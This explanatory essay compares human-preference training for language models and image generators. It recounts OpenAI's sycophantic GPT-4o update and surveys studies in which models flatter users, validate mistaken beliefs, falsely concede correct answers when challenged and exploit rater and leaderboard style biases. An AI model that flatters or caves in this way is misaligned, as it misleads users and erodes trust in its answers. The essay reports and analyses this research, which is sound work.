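OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model because users seemed to like it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind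 of feedback that the update had added to training, so a model that had only learned to please people would have passed.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

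In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also concedes that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

Neither account shows how much of the change came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made it worse in some cases, but it doesn't report training a version without either. In remarks quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT project and has since left the company, calls any use of thumbs-up data "risky".

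### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Researchers had warned of this earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. They then compared how the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored truthful answers and persuasive ones that agreed with the user. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

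The team deliberately made the test severe by generating 4,096 agreeing answers to each prompt and keeping the one that a similar preference model scored highest, so ordinary flattery would probably do worse. Human raters also tended to prefer truthful answers that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the raters weren't the people who held the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up, their errors suggest that convincing falsehoods fooled them, not that they enjoyed hearing their own views repeated.

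Sharma's team also looked at ordinary preference labels. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

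Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues found a similarly weak effect in three datasets (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The "gap" below is how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
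|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | users, for their own prompts | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user had a fact right. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who reward it. The last column raises a concern about having prompt authors do the judging, since knowing what they asked for doesn't make them good judges of whether they are right. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, they favoured agreement most strongly when they were wrong. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so authorship may not be the reason.

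Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels, but a weak preference in the data can become a strong tendency in a model trained on it. Similarly, if people choose illustrations over other images 60% of the time, an image generator trained on their choices can end up producing mostly illustrations.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified, with half assigned to each. Those told their behaviour was justified rated the answers 9% higher than the others did, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

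This is good evidence that advice can earn higher ratings while making people less willing to make amends. But the alternative to flattery was condemnation, so the study doesn't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. Given that alternative, 9% seems small. The team also chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. In a separate test, 11 language models sided with the writers of Reddit posts 51% of the time on average, though the community had judged those writers to be in the wrong.

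### Length, lists and a cheerful tone

People's judgments of text also depend on how it looks. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a strong bias of this kind. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still treats length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as sources of bias that need correcting.

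LMArena's text leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, adjusts for some of this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(strength of model A − strength of model B + γ × style difference)

For length, the style difference starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

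so 520 words against 500 gives only 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The program estimates γ from the votes, along with the strength of each model. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ absorbs that advantage and the models get no credit for it. The full version also counts headers, lists and bold text.

LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, published the first adjusted ranking. In it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version in which the coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times that for headers.

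The later version also adjusts for tone. According to Arena, as the site is now called, very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although they may also have been longer or come from better models. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of comparisons. Arena attributes this to people who type "Roast me" and vote for a model that does. So people who ask for an unpleasant answer sometimes prefer it to a pleasant one. This fits the finding that, when prompts asked for ugly pictures, scores trained on the choices of the people who wrote the prompts performed better.

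Adjusting for length can also remove credit that an answer deserves. A full explanation of a proof is longer than a bare result and may be better for that reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also arises when attractiveness is subtracted from portrait scores. The right correction also depends on the task. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style had different effects on answers from search tools, so the ranking for those tools went back to the plain formula. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

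Developers have an incentive to exploit whatever remains. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta had not made clear that the version of Llama 4 it entered was "customized" for human preference. That version dropped in the ranking after the adjustment for style and tone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some companies get much more of the leaderboard's data than others, which helps them overfit to the leaderboard.

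In 2026, Arena began ranking image generators separately in seven categories, such as portraits and commercial design, and introduced a filter that removed about 15% of prompts as noise. A correction like the one for text would be harder to design for images, because a program can count words, but the colours and lighting of a picture are often part of what the user asked for.

### Text and images compared

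Raters seem to agree about text slightly more often than about pictures. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5), and that a separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). In *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, annotators agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless. ImageReward's raters, who compared pictures, agreed 65.3% of the time.

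But the difficulty of the pairs matters at least as much as the medium. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65 to 85%, depending on the raters' skill and the difficulty of the comparison. Agreement among image raters spanned a similar range when researchers varied the generators.

Agreement rates for text and pictures are also close when people choose among four options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that hired raters picked the same text as the researchers 38% of the time in one task and 46% in another. Strangers who predicted chat users' favourite pictures, usually from sets of four, were right 42% of the time. These figures give little support to the idea that taste in pictures is far more personal than taste in text.

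A clearer difference between text and pictures is that many written answers are true or false. China was the largest rice producer in 2020, whatever the user believes. Raters can also check an answer against a source text when the task supplies one. On such tasks, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because about 57% of the prompts collected for InstructGPT asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is usually no correct answer. Pictures also have parts that a program can check, such as the number of apples or the spelling of a sign.

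A picture also shows most of its content at once. Beth sees immediately that she has a skyline, not a park, but someone reading a long answer has to work through it and may need to look things up. A quick look at a picture can still miss a sixth finger, but in text, even a long conversation may not expose the fault. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the approving model as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the condemning one that way. Researchers could compare the two media by having people judge pairs of texts and pairs of images after a few seconds and again after several minutes, then counting how often they change their minds.

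Text and image prompts both vary in how completely they state what the user wants. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The annotators for *RMB* received a list of key features for each prompt and chose the five they thought mattered most, which presumably raised their agreement by reducing guesswork. Text requests usually name a task but may leave out the reader, the tone and the length. An image prompt can leave out nearly everything the user will see, as "city scene" does. Arena says that underspecified prompts distort image rankings, although its published examples of noise are mostly requests for something other than an image, such as a résumé or a video.

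On LMArena's video leaderboard, several people can vote on the same pair, and LMArena also ranks the models using only votes from the people who wrote the prompts. Comparing the two rankings partly measures what other voters miss. The same comparison for image generators would show which ones please other voters more than the people who wrote the prompts.

Letting users ask for changes is a safer remedy for pictures than for factual answers. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions in Sharma and colleagues' tests. A language model shouldn't give way when its first answer was true. But if Beth says that her city needs more trees, an image generator should normally just add them, because she is the authority on the city she has in mind.

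Language models are technically easier to train this way, because DPO can use their probabilities without an approximation. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is also easier to calculate. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to each piece of text, whereas DPOK, an early method for images, could only use an upper bound on the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain. These differences affect how accurately developers can train on the labels, but not what the labels mean. A language model can still give a high probability to a flattering falsehood, just as an image generator can readily produce a picture that nobody asked for.

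Over-trained image generators produce glaring colours, warped rackets and the same city every time, while over-trained language models can become longer-winded, more cheerful or more flattering. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 that training rewards a model for exploiting quirks in how people label.

The evidence on flattery is mixed, because a preference model also rewards truthfulness. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds of sycophancy increased: tailoring feedback to the user's opinion and repeating the user's mistakes. But repeated mistakes became less common when Sharma and colleagues instead used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model.

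They also tested much stronger selection on a model instructed to flatter. For each of the hardest misconceptions, they took the answer that the preference model scored highest out of 4,096. It was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have cut this to about 25%, the share of misconceptions for which the model never produced a truthful answer. The difference of about 50 percentage points came from cases where the preference model scored a sycophantic answer above the truthful ones.

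### Is beauty the flattery of images?

Beauty in a picture and flattery in an answer both please the judge and can hide a failure to do what the user needed. But an answer that agrees with a mistaken user is wrong even if the user is delighted, whereas a picture's success depends on what the user wanted. The same beautiful skyline is a success for Arthur and a failure for Beth, who wanted a park.

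This difference doesn't hold for every request. If a nursing student asks for a diagram of the heart and the valves are in the wrong place, the diagram is wrong even if it looks good, and the student may not notice. Someone who asks for a birthday toast, however, wants a text that pleases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction or resistance, and a similar rule would suit pictures. An attractive but inaccurate picture does the same harm as flattery when it has to match something besides the user's wishes, such as a heart, a shoe on sale or a real person's face.

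Another weakness of the analogy is that flattery depends on who is asking. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, assistants gave warmer feedback on a text if the user said they liked it and harsher feedback if the user said they disliked it. A general beauty score is the same for everyone, so it is more like length, bold text and a cheerful tone, which please many readers whatever they believe.

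Image generators adapt to their users in this way through personal profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a paragraph about the user just before a question designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference. This effect is a fault in language models, but a profile in an image generator is meant to shift the output towards the user's taste. That shift becomes a problem when the user needs something different, such as when a designer who loves warm colours needs a picture of a grey street.

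It may also help to ask whether people would still want the output if they knew how the system had arrived at it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people would stop liking flattery once they could see it, though they didn't test this. Someone may happily leave a landscape on the wall after learning that training made it more vivid, but they have better reason to object if they learn that a generator quietly slimmed their portrait. The portrait is flattery because it gives a false impression of a particular person in order to please them.

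### Written principles, rubrics and checkable rewards

Language-model developers now use much more than people's choices. The preference model for Claude 2 combined human judgments of helpfulness with an AI model's judgments of harmlessness. Written instructions can also change what an existing preference model rewards. When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same model favoured replies that were less sycophantic, without any new labels.

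But written criteria can also bring flattery back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness. They didn't mention sycophancy in their instructions, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric and on another that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposing ones, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. At step 10, the gap between the original and opposing rubrics had been 0.3 percentage points.

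The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and for 20 values chosen at random the gaps went in both directions. Still, writing down what a judge should reward doesn't guarantee that the judge will reward the truth. The checklists that Krea and others use for pictures are less exposed to this problem than a rubric that asked whether a picture was "appealing" would be, because questions like "Is there a sewing machine?" leave little room for pleasing anyone.

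When a program can check a model's answer, the reward doesn't have to depend on human approval. Correctness is one of the rewards on OpenAI's list, and GRPO, a training method, comes from a 2024 language-model paper on mathematical reasoning. Flow-GRPO later applied both GRPO and checkable rewards to image generation.

Most borrowing has gone from language models to image generators, which is unsurprising because language models dominate alignment research. Liu and colleagues counted papers on alignment in July 2025 and found that 98% were about language models and 2% about diffusion models. Image researchers have also adopted a method for learning from labels like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, and Diffusion-KTO does the same for pictures. A thumbs-up gives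 the developer nearly all the information that matters about a mad panda made for fun, but for the heart diagram it could reward misplaced valves unless the student already knew where they belong.
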